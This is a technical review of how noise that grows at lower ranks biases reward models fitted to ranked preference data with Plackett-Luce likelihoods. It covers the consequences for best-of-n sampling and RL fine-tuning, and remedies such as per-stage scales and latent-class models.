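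But a reward model has to judge responses that nobody has ranked, using features it has learned from ranked ones. Suppose the true reward is twice a response's accuracy score plus its clarity score. In the training lists, A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0 for both, so their rewards are again 2, 1 and 0. The model learns the value of accuracy mostly from first picks, where A is usually chosen, and the value of clarity mostly from second picks between B and C.

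The full-ranking fit gives accuracy a coefficient of 1.58 and clarity a coefficient of 0.60, so accuracy counts 2.6 times as much as clarity when it should count twice as much. Suppose a new response P has an accuracy of 1 and a clarity of 0, and another, Q, has an accuracy of 0 and a clarity of 2.3.

| Fit | Reward of P | Reward of Q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2.00 | 2.30 | Q |
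| Top choice | 2.00 | 2.30 | Q |
| All pairs | 1.65 | 1.56 | P |
| Full ranking | 1.58 | 1.39 | P |

More rankings of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the coefficients have already converged to the wrong ratio. But the mistake affects only fairly close comparisons. If accuracy and clarity are independent and normally distributed with the same variance among new responses, the full-ranking fit puts about 3% of random pairs in the wrong order.

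In real data, the reward model risks underweighting features that mainly separate poor responses from worse ones. If most responses with a certain fault rank near the bottom anyway, the model learns how bad the fault is from noisy picks and penalizes it too little.

### What happens when developers use the biased reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, such as 0.79, doesn't affect best-of-$n$ sampling, because the highest-scoring response stays the same. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make the more general point that to identify good responses, a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing transformation. By that standard, even the uneven rewards of 1.58, 0.60 and 0 are good enough for choosing among A, B and C.

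Best-of-$n$ sampling gets worse when the order of responses changes, as it does for P and Q. With the same normal spread of accuracy and clarity, the response that the full-ranking fit selects still achieves 99.5% of the improvement in true reward that perfect scoring would give, for any $n$. However, it gains about 20% less clarity and about 4% more accuracy than it would under perfect scoring, which a developer who tracked only average quality could easily miss.

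Reinforcement learning is different because it uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. The usual objective, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first has moved from the second. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the optimum, the result is

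$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau} .$$

Replacing $r$ with $c\,r$ has the same effect as replacing $\tau$ with $\tau/c$. With $c = 0.79$, the penalty is effectively 1.27 times as strong, so the model stays closer to where it started. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem when applied to full rankings, because the fit shrinks the implied rewards and the language model moves less.

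The table shows the optimum for a model that originally produced A, B and C equally often, with $\tau = 1$.

| Reward used in training | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
| True reward times 0.79 | 60.2% | 27.4% | 12.4% | 1.48 |
| Full-ranking fit, each reward free | 63.2% | 23.8% | 13.0% | 1.50 |

A developer who tunes $\tau$ based on output quality, or rescales the rewards to a fixed variance, would correct a common multiplier without knowing it was there.

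No choice of $\tau$ can correct the uneven version. The penalty acts as if it were 1.02 times as strong in the choice between A and B, but 1.66 times as strong between B and C, so training suppresses C, the worst response, less than it should. The overall effect is small in this example. At the same distance from the original model, the best possible policy would have a mean reward of 1.505 and produce C 11.4% of the time, compared with 1.502 and 13.0% for the uneven fit.

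Errors at the bottom of the list also do less harm, if the calculation by Zhang and colleagues is a guide, and shrinkage from noisy lower picks barely changes the gap at the top. Noise is more worrying for a feature such as clarity, which the reward model learns from the weaker responses in training lists but which also matters among strong ones.

### What the theory guarantees, and what it assumes

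Several theorems seem to say that none of this should happen. All of them assume that one set of rewards governs every stage.

Zhu and colleagues' convergence result for the full-ranking and all-pairs fits includes error bounds. For rewards linear in $d$ features, these bounds shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ as the number of rankings $n$ grows, apart from a term for the chosen confidence level. Only the full-ranking bound grows with the length of the list, and Zhu and colleagues think this difference probably comes from a loose proof.

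Best-of-$n$ sampling can fail even without unequal noise, because under Plackett-Luce a reward estimate that is accurate on average can still lead to bad choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward gives an expected true reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, for any number of comparisons above one. They address this by lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly.

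Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, give a condition for safely extracting pairs from a ranking. Among the comparisons the analyst keeps, the odds that $i$ beats $j$ must equal $e^{r_i - r_j}$ for every pair. Under Plackett-Luce, this condition holds if the analyst keeps all pairs, only the pairs that include one of the top $k$ places, or only the pairs within the bottom $k$ places.

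It doesn't hold for neighbouring places alone, unless all the rewards are equal. With equal stage scales in the example, A should beat C at odds of 7.4 to 1. If the analyst keeps only the rankings where they are neighbours, the odds fall to 4.2 to 1, because A and C are neighbours more often when A has done unusually badly or C unusually well.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) extends the analysis to likelihood-based losses on pairs, which include the loss used for reward models. Under Plackett-Luce, an analyst can give each stage any weight, including zero, as long as every pair settled by the same pick gets equal weight. If the analyst also weights particular pairs of responses, each pair's weight must be the same whichever response wins, and the weighted pairs must link all the responses together.

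For a class of symmetric noise distributions that includes the normal, Zhao and Xia prove that the estimate is consistent only if every pair of rank positions has the same weight, even when the analyst uses the correct formula for the probability of each pair. Dropping pairs of low-ranked responses therefore biases the estimate under normal noise, but not under Gumbel noise.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that extracting every available pair from a partial ranking and weighting them equally can leave an error that remains even with unlimited data from a true Plackett-Luce model.

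Unequal stage scales break the odds condition. Pairs that include the first-placed response still have odds of $e^{r_i - r_j}$, and alone they would give the true rewards. Pairs between second place and the places below it have odds of $e^{0.5(r_i - r_j)}$, and alone they would give half the true rewards. Pooling them mixes the two scales in proportions that differ from pair to pair. In the example, the pooled odds are 2.6 for A over B and 1.9 for B over C, although both should be 2.7. The theorems for combining stages require every stage to imply the same rewards.

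### When is the bias worth accepting?

Discarding noisy picks makes the estimates less precise, because those picks still contain information. If the analyst knows that the second-stage scale is 0.5, the second picks add 22% to the information that first picks give about the common multiplier. With a scale of 1, they would add 59%.

Han and Xu's simulations show how large the loss can be when Plackett-Luce holds. In one set, they generated about 5,800 rankings of five items each, drawn from a pool of 200 items with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. The last column below gives the number of rankings each method would need to match the precision of the full likelihood, calculated from their standard deviations.

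| Fit | Standard deviation of an estimated reward | Rankings needed, relative to full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.146 | 1.0 |
| All pairs | 0.153 | 1.1 |
| Top two places | 0.196 | 1.8 |
| Top choice | 0.279 | 3.7 |

Using only the top choice would require almost four times as many rankings. Using all pairs comes close to the full likelihood. In a separate experiment, Han and Xu measured the largest error across all items and found that using all pairs did better than the full likelihood about one time in five.

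More data reduces the random error but not the bias. In the three-response example, the large-sample variance of the multiplier is about $2.36/n$ for the top-choice fit and $1.31/n$ for the full-ranking fit, but the full-ranking fit also has a squared bias of 0.044. The full-ranking fit therefore has the smaller mean squared error up to about 24 rankings, after which the top-choice fit is better. For the ratio between the two gaps, which rescaling can't correct, the switch comes at about 46 rankings. Both thresholds are rough because they apply large-sample formulas to small samples. With 10,000 rankings, the full-ranking fit's multiplier would have a standard error of 0.011 but still be wrong by 0.21, so a narrow confidence interval would not mean the estimate was accurate.

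These changeover points are low because there are only three responses and every ranking includes all of them. With many items to estimate, random error remains important at much larger numbers of rankings. Suppose that in Han and Xu's simulation every pick after the first had a scale of 0.5. The full-ranking fit would shrink the rewards to about 0.65 of their true size. For rewards spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the typical bias would be about 0.10. Combined with the standard deviation of 0.146, this would give a typical error of about 0.18, well below the 0.28 of the top-choice fit. Each item already appears in about 145 rankings on average, and the top-choice fit would need more than five times as many to match the full-ranking fit's error.

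The case for using all the ranks is stronger if the aim is only to put similar responses in the right order. The shrinkage is then nearly uniform and does not harm the ordering, so accuracy depends on the ratio of the shrunken gaps to the random error. For lists of five nearly equal responses, fitting the full likelihood orders them more accurately than fitting only the top choices, unless the later scales fall below about 0.35, meaning that later picks are nearly three times as noisy as the first. The threshold is about 0.43 for lists of three and 0.28 for lists of nine.

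Reward models don't fit either case exactly. Each response typically appears in a single ranking, which favours using every rank, but the network also learns shared features from very many rankings, and for those features the bias can remain after the random error has averaged out. A developer with few rankings, each of similar responses, therefore gains little from dropping the lower ranks. The bias is a greater risk when the dataset is large, the lists are long and the responses differ widely in quality, because the network can then estimate the wrong trade-off between features very precisely.

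## What happens when models are trained on full rankings, top choices or pairs?

Using more of each ranking often improves training when the labels are clean, but the benefit can disappear when they are noisy. The choice of loss function often matters more than the number of ranks it uses. Of five relevant studies from 2024 to 2026, three add noise deliberately, but none limits it to chosen rank positions, so none directly tests the bias that noisy lower picks should cause.

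### How many ranks are worth using?

Tang and Feng (2025) varied rank depth in *Beyond Pairwise*. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, extends direct preference optimization (DPO) from pairs to rankings. They generated several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and took the preferences from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the best response or the top few.

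The experiments used two choice models, Plackett-Luce and Mallows-RMJ. In Mallows-RMJ, the chance of picking a response depends only on how many of the others rank above it in an underlying order, not on the size of the reward gaps. Each response ranked above it multiplies the chance by a constant. With a constant of 0.5 and three responses, the chances are 57%, 29% and 14%.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version of the score that adjusts for answer length.

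| Loss | Labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs from the top two ranks | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
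| Mallows-RMJ | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top three of five | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Full ranking of five | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Plackett-Luce training on the best of five beat pairwise DPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the two were level after adjusting for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Even the strongest method, Mallows-RMJ with the top two ranks, was less than a point ahead of DPO on the adjusted score. Results for other base models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 59.8% to 56.1% before the adjustment but lost by 55.6% to 58.0% after it. On Mistral-7B, it won by 37.6% to 19.9% before the adjustment and 29.6% to 23.3% after it.

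Adding the second rank helped under Mallows-RMJ but not under Plackett-Luce. Beyond the second rank, the Mallows-RMJ scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval 2, while on Arena-Hard they were slightly higher with the top three ranks. Most of these differences are small given the uncertainty, since the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the Arena-Hard intervals extend about 2 points in each direction. The adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard errors of about 0.3 points, much smaller than the fall from 42.0% with two ranks to 39.9% with the full ranking. But those errors cover only the choice of test questions, and a second training run could give a different pattern.

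Tang and Feng suggest that lower-ranked responses may be harder to tell apart, so a deeper ranking adds more noise, but they didn't control or measure the noise at any rank. Their labels came from a reward model that scores every response, so fatigue and indifference can't explain any drop in reliability at lower ranks. The reward model could still have misjudged responses that were close in quality, wherever they ranked.

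The Mallows-RMJ loss also changes as the ranking gets deeper. When only the best response is known, the loss compares it with each of the other four. With the full ranking, it compares only neighbours: first with second at a weight of 4, second with third at 3, third with fourth at 2, and fourth with fifth at 1. A deeper ranking therefore replaces easy comparisons, such as first against fifth, with the closest ones in the list. This could hurt training even if the labels were equally reliable at every rank.

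Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, found no such decline. They also used UltraFeedback prompts and a Skywork reward model, but their five responses came from five models of varying ability, and they kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were well separated. As they increased the number of ranked responses, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got better at recovering the whole order and at identifying the best response, both with a Plackett-Luce version of DPO and with their own new method.

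The filtering may explain the difference, because it removed the close comparisons that a labeller is most likely to get wrong. If so, lower ranks are worth using when their order is clear. However, Haldar and colleagues lengthened the list, whereas Tang and Feng kept five responses and used more of their order. The two studies also used different losses and measures of success. Neither varied only the noise, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation.

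### Do full rankings beat pairs?

Haldar and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on pairs with its Plackett-Luce version on full rankings, using the same number of optimization steps for both. They ordered each prompt's five responses by how likely the model was to produce them, adjusted for length, and measured the correlation with the reward model's order. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after training on pairs and 0.113 after training on full rankings. On two other models, full rankings added about 0.005, and one of those gains was within the margin of error.

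Even this small advantage may partly reflect how the two methods were matched. A full ranking contains five responses and a pair contains only two, so if each step used the same number of examples, the model trained on full rankings learned from more text and more comparisons in the same number of steps.

Changing the loss had a larger effect than switching from pairs to rankings. The paper's new method, ranked f-divergence preference optimization, treats each ranking as evidence about two distributions, one of preferred responses and one of rejected responses. The loss trains the language model to separate them, using an f-divergence to measure how far apart they are. The version based on reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence reached a correlation of 0.165 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. This was 0.052 above Plackett-Luce, about four times the gain from switching to rankings.

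The method also produced better answers than the Plackett-Luce version of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the version based on total variation, another f-divergence, beat the untrained base model 55% to 95% of the time across four models, compared with 49% to 69% for Plackett-Luce DPO. This comparison didn't include pairwise DPO, so the evidence that training on rankings works better than training on pairs comes only from the test of recovering the order.

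A response can be preferred in one comparison and rejected in another, and the weight the loss gives each role depends on the response's rank. The shares below are for a list of five responses and follow from the weights that Haldar and colleagues chose.

| Rank position | Share of the preferred weight | Share of the rejected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 13% |
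| 4 | 10% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 54.3% |

If a labeller swaps the first two responses by mistake, each one's share of the preferred weight changes by 10 percentage points and its share of the rejected weight by 4. Swapping the last two changes these shares by 10 and about 26 points, respectively. The loss is therefore more sensitive to ranking mistakes at the bottom than at the top. The filtered data would have hidden this weakness, because few closely matched responses remained at any rank.

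Tang and Feng compared two ways of training on the same rankings. They split each top-two ranking of five responses into seven pairs, four with the winner ahead and three with the runner-up ahead, and trained DPO on them. The resulting model scored 9 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than one given Plackett-Luce training on the same rankings, and 7 points lower after the length adjustment.

If the labels followed Plackett-Luce, both losses should approach the same rewards given enough data, since an analyst can safely keep all the pairs that involve one of the top two places. The gap must therefore have another cause, such as limited data, training details or labels that don't follow Plackett-Luce. One possibility is overfitting to correlated pairs, which OpenAI encountered when it shuffled the pairs for InstructGPT's reward model.

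### An earlier result that favoured pairs

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that pairs gave better results with simulated robots. Its method, LiRE, builds a ranked list of short clips of robot behaviour by asking for one comparison at a time. It compares a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where the new clip belongs, and so on until it finds the right place. The reward model learns from the finished lists, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then uses its rewards to train the robot on a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

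A scripted labeller compared clips by their true reward, with no added noise at any rank, and declared a tie when the rewards were close. The table shows the average success rate over eight tasks, such as closing a box or pulling a lever.

| Loss used on the ranked lists | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 74.8% | 82.9% |
| Listwise | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000. With 500, nearly all of the difference in the averages comes from one task, in which the robot had to press a button with a wall in the way. It succeeded 79% of the time with the pairwise loss and 18% with the listwise loss. Without that task, the averages are 74.2% and 74.0%. With 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise loss still has the higher average across the other seven tasks, 83.1% to 76.7%.

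However, Choi and colleagues did not use the full Plackett-Luce likelihood as their listwise loss. They sampled ten clips from a list, gave them target scores that fell in equal steps from rank to rank, and trained the reward model to match each clip's resulting probability of coming first. Equal steps make the gap between first and second place the same as the gap between fifth and sixth, so if the true gaps are unequal, the targets are wrong even when the ranking is perfect. The pairwise loss uses only the order, so its advantage here is weak evidence of how well Plackett-Luce handles noise.

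The ranked lists themselves were useful. With the same 500 comparisons and the same form of pairwise loss, training on independently chosen pairs gave an average success rate of only 53.7%. Because LiRE put the clips in order, the results of many comparisons that nobody had made could be inferred, which gave about 11 training pairs for every comparison requested.

### What happens when the rankings are noisy?

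Inferring so many pairs from each answer could also spread the effect of a mistake. Choi and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing answers with a probability of up to 30%. Success rates fell less with LiRE than with training on independent pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of the answers reversed still did better than training on independent pairs with none reversed. The experiment used only the pairwise loss, so it doesn't show whether a listwise loss would have been more sensitive to reversed answers.

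Every comparison had the same chance of being wrong, but the noise was still uneven across ranks as a side effect of how LiRE builds its lists. For example, a new clip might belong at the top of a list that already contains seven clips. If the noise reverses its first comparison, with the fourth clip, and the later answers are correct, the new clip ends up four places too low. A clip that belongs just above the fourth would move only one place after the same mistake. The reported results don't separate the effects of the noise by rank.

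*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared long and short rankings under increasing noise. It ranked comparisons between responses by strength of preference, rather than ranking the responses themselves. If people strongly prefer A to B but only slightly prefer C to D, the comparison of A with B ranks higher. Each ranking ends with a reference point that scores zero and represents no preference. The training loss is the Plackett-Luce likelihood, but it uses the difference in reward between the two responses in each comparison instead of the reward of a single response.

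The comparisons came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the strength of each preference by how much the four people agreed, and took the preference itself from one person's answer, chosen at random. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 30 times with different splits of the data. With the original strengths, the models averaged 55.6% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Longer rankings did better than shorter ones, up to the longest they tried, which averaged 4.58 comparisons.

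They then shuffled the strengths among a randomly chosen share of the annotations. When they shuffled half of the data, the long rankings did worse than the Bradley-Terry baseline, while rankings of two comparisons were affected much less. But with completely random strengths, even rankings of two comparisons scored 47.7% on RewardBench 2, about 5 points below the baseline, and rankings of four did worse still.

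Longer rankings contain a larger share of noisy pairs, which helps to explain why length matters. A ranking of two comparisons implies three pairs: each comparison against the reference point, and the two against each other. Only the last depends on the strengths, so a third of the pairs are noisy. A ranking of five implies 15 pairs, of which 10 depend on the strengths, so the noisy share rises to two thirds. The share of pairs between losing responses grows in the same way as a ranking of responses gets longer.

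The shuffling ignored rank, so the experiment does not test rank-dependent noise. It also did not affect the final pick, which is always between the last remaining comparison and the reference point, because the comparison wins whatever its strength. The added noise therefore affected only the earlier picks, whereas a tired annotator would probably make more mistakes on the later ones. The experiment does show that the best ranking length can depend on the noise, since the same long rankings were the best choice with clean data but worse than the baseline with noisy data.

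Kaufmann and colleagues also ran smaller tests on simulated control tasks, where they added random errors of roughly the same spread to all the true rewards and then ranked 16 comparisons at a time. On a swimming task without noise, their reward model identified the better clip 97.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for Bradley-Terry. At the highest noise level, the figures were 71.6% and 71.4%. Each setting had only five runs, and most of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The results are consistent with noise removing the advantage of longer rankings, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

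### More responses on a fixed budget

A developer with a budget for a limited number of comparisons can rank more responses to each prompt or cover more prompts. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, but for data used to test reward models, not train them. A good test set should predict how much quality a developer loses by optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward model.

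They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They then checked how closely each copy's test-set accuracy tracked the results of using it in best-of-$n$ sampling and in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

With noiseless labels, moving from two to five responses per prompt raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-$n$ sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Wen and colleagues then compared test sets that took the same number of comparisons to rank with a sorting algorithm. Each comparison had Bradley-Terry noise with a spread of 0.5. For best-of-$n$ sampling, ranking more responses per prompt worked better than adding prompts, but the benefit levelled off quickly when the total number of comparisons was small.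 For PPO, ranking more responses had no significant advantage.

The simulation used noise with the same spread in every comparison, from the top of the list to the bottom. If people take less care over later picks, it probably overstates the value of longer lists.

Another of their experiments suggests which ranks matter most in a test set. They sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward, then built separate test sets from pairs drawn from different parts of the order. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the most informative pairs compared a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one, probably because PPO pushes the language model further towards responses with high rewards. Careless ranking in the lower half of a list may therefore harm a test set meant for best-of-$n$ sampling more than one meant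 for reinforcement learning.

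## Which models and losses allow for rank-dependent noise?

The most direct remedy is to give each stage its own scale and estimate the scales together with the rewards. This removes the bias if the picks differ only in how noisy they are, and it also works fairly well when the noise has a different shape from the one the model assumes. The evidence comes from surveys, horse races and simulations, because none of the training experiments in the previous section used stage scales.

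### Dropping the lower ranks

The oldest remedy is to keep only the ranks that seem trustworthy. At a rank depth of $d$, the likelihood keeps the first $d$ factors of the Plackett-Luce product:

$$P_d = \prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{i_j}}} .$$

Responses below rank $d$ stay in the denominators, so the fit still accounts for the top $d$ being preferred to them, but it doesn't assume that the lower responses are equally good. Stata treats items that a person left unranked the same way.

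To choose $d$, an analyst fits the model to the first choices, adds the second choices, and runs the likelihood-ratio test for equal coefficients. If the test doesn't reject, the analyst pools the two ranks and tests the third, continuing until a test rejects.

Which ranks this procedure rejects depends heavily on the amount of data. For the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, an analyst who knows these proportions and compares only the overall multiplier at each stage needs about 160 rankings for an 80% chance of detecting a second-stage scale of 0.5. The same chance of detecting a scale of 0.9 takes about 4,700. A small study will therefore keep some noisy ranks, and a large preference dataset will reject ranks that would have done almost no harm. The test also rejects careful rankings when the noise isn't Gumbel.

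A better guide is how well the fitted model predicts first choices in held-out rankings. Nair and colleagues tested this in simulations with eight items. Fitting deeper ranks made the ordinary Plackett-Luce model's predictions worse when the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, and better when it was Gumbel.

### Estimating a scale for each stage

Hausman and Ruud introduced the model with stage scales in 1987. In a neural reward model, the loss for one ranking would be

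$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[\lambda_k r_\theta(x,y_{i_k}) - \ln\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r_\theta(x,y_{i_j})}\right], \qquad \lambda_1=1,\quad \lambda_k=e^{a_k},$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the network's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts the numbers $a_2,\dots,a_{K-1}$ along with the network's weights, and the exponential keeps every scale positive. A list of seven responses needs only five extra numbers. In the ranking version of direct preference optimization, $\lambda_k$ multiplies the constant $\beta$, so each stage has its own $\beta$.

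The scale changes what the network learns from a ranking. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the ranker returned A, B, C. With equal scales, the second stage's upward push on B slightly outweighed the first stage's downward push of 0.245. With a second-stage scale of 0.5, the upward push is only $0.5\times(1-0.622)=0.189$, so B's reward goes down.

The scale rises when the ranker picks better responses at that stage than the model predicts, and falls when the picks are worse. It stops changing when the average reward of the picked responses matches the model's prediction.

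In *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (2020), Castelein, Fok and Paap estimated these scales for 2,261 Dutch people who had ranked 16 political goals shown in random order. Their parameter divides the rewards instead of multiplying them, so its inverse corresponds to the stage scale. This inverse falls from 1 at the first pick to 0.91 at the second, 0.74 at the fifth, 0.50 at the tenth and 0.22 at the last.

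Allowing for this decline changed the rewards much as the three-response example suggests. Near the top, the gap between "maintain order" and "humane society" rose from 0.78 with equal scales to 1.00 with stage scales. At the bottom, the gap between caring for immigrants and defence forces rose from 0.77 to 2.22. If the stage-scale model is right, the equal-scale fit shrank the upper gap by about a fifth and the lower one by about two thirds. Some of the apparent decline could still come from the Gumbel assumption, which both fits share.

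In the simulations by Nair and colleagues, the logit model with stage scales showed no drift with any of the four noise distributions, and its predictions of first choices improved as they added ranks. However, its coefficients were less precise at the deeper ranks, because some of the data went into estimating the scales. The model also predicted last choices worse than the ordinary fit did in both real surveys. Someone who wants a reward model to recognize the worst response should test that ability separately.

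It's safest to fix the first stage's scale at 1 before looking at the data. Using whichever stage turns out most reliable as the reference inflates the rewards, because that stage probably looks reliable partly by luck. Castelein and colleagues simulated 15 successive choices with constant noise, and using the most reliable choice as the reference raised an average coefficient from 1.00 to 1.17.

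A single scale per stage also assumes that every feature loses influence at the same rate. If annotators judge the top responses on accuracy and the rest on length, no set of stage scales will describe their choices accurately. The second pick from four responses may also differ in noise from the second pick from nine, so a dataset with lists of different lengths may need separate scales for each length.

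### Can scales and rewards be told apart when every prompt is new?

Each response in preference data usually appears in only one ranking, whereas a survey about phones has the same few products in hundreds of rankings. If every response had its own free reward, one ranking per prompt would give no information about the stage scales, because the fit could make each observed ranking almost certain under any scales by spreading the rewards far enough apart.

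The noise scales can be estimated because the network applies the same reward function to every prompt. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity. First picks across many prompts determine the two weights, even if no response appears twice. The weights then predict how reliable the later picks should be, and if those picks are less reliable than predicted, the fitted noise scales account for the difference.

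This works only if the first picks contain enough information about the differences that matter lower down. Suppose the rewards are 5, 1 and 0. In 1,000 rankings, the second response comes first about 18 times and the third about 7 times. With only these 25 or so first picks, the estimated gap between the two responses' rewards has a standard error of about 0.46, so a gap of 1 is hard to distinguish from a gap of 0.5. The many second picks between the two responses don't resolve this, because they determine only the gap multiplied by the scale.

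A flexible network makes this harder because it can give all poor responses similar rewards, which looks like a low scale at the late stages. Lists made up entirely of poor responses would reveal the difference, because poor responses would then fill the top ranks too.

Overfitting is another difficulty, because once a network has memorized its training rankings, larger scales nearly always raise the training likelihood, even at stages where the ranker was guessing. A developer could avoid this by periodically freezing the network and fitting only the scales on held-out prompts. Engineers already do something similar in temperature scaling, where they correct a trained model's overconfidence by dividing its scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

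### When people differ in how far down they can rank

A single set of stage scales describes the average ranker. *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data* (Vijfvinkel, 2017), a bachelor's thesis in econometrics, gives an example in which 1% of people can rank only their top two of six items and the other 99% can rank all six. Dropping everything below the second rank would avoid bias but discard good information from nearly everyone.

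Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, instead estimate how many people can rank to each depth. A person in class $k$ picks the top $k$ items according to Plackett-Luce and puts the rest in random order. If $p_k$ is the share of people in class $k$, then

$$P(i_1\succ\dots\succ i_K)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}p_k\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r_{i_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r_{i_l}}}\right]\frac{1}{(K-k)!} .$$

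The last factor is the probability of any particular order among the $K-k$ items that the person can't rank. The classes are unobserved, so fitting the model involves estimating the probability that each person belongs to each class.

Suppose people are ranking A, B and C, and half of them are careful throughout while the other half guess after the first pick. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, someone who returns A, B, C has a 59% chance of being careful, while someone who returns A, C, B has a 35% chance. The fit therefore gives the second pick more weight in A, B, C than in A, C, B. This is efficient when the rewards are right, but a reward model that is wrong about B and C would give less weight to the rankings that could correct it.

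Vijfvinkel tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people ranking four items. 30% of the people could rank only their favourite, 30% could rank two items and 40% could rank all four. Fitting the full rankings shrank one coefficient from its true value of −0.75 to −0.32, while the top-choice and latent-class fits both averaged −0.76. Across all ten coefficients, the latent-class fit had typical errors 11% to 21% smaller than the top-choice fit.

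The latent-class model did badly in a second simulation, where everyone could rank all four items but the value they placed on one feature varied widely. It estimated that 40% of them couldn't rank anything, and put the average coefficient at −1.22 instead of −0.75. The model assumes shared tastes, so it treats rankings from people with unusual tastes as random.

The same confusion may affect real surveys. Fok and colleagues analyzed the Dutch political rankings and found that 4% of people could not reliably name even their top goal. When Castelein and colleagues repeated the analysis and let tastes vary, they no longer found this group.

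Developers can model the different tastes directly, but this takes longer lists than many of them collect. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several Plackett-Luce reward models at once, one for each group of annotators or each criterion. With $g$ groups, rankings of fewer than $2g$ responses can't always identify the groups, so two groups need at least four responses. The method lengthens short lists by generating extra responses and placing them, unranked, below the original ones. On UltraFeedback, over 81% of the extra responses scored below the existing ones, so most placements were reasonable but some were wrong. A developer would also have to add stage scales, because the model assumes equal reliability at every stage within each group.

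### When care comes and goes within a ranking

The latent-class model assumes that once people start guessing, they guess to the end of the list. It therefore fits poorly when someone picks the best and worst items first and then ranks the middle ones less reliably.

Castelein and colleagues let each person move between several phases during a ranking, each with its own scale. After every pick, the person moves from phase $m$ to phase $n$ with probability $q_{mn}$. In this hidden Markov model, the next phase depends only on the current one, and the phases are not observed directly. Sixteen items and four phases allow over a billion sequences of phases, but updating the probability of each phase after every pick avoids listing them.

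Their best version has a careful phase, a noisier phase, a phase of pure guessing and a final careful phase. The latent-class model is a special case with one careful phase, followed by a guessing phase that nobody leaves. The table compares how well four models, all of which let tastes vary, fit the political rankings. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
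|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | 135 | −62,369 |
| One scale per stage | 149 | −62,193 |
| Latent classes | 150 | −62,207 |
| Four phases | 144 | −62,152 |

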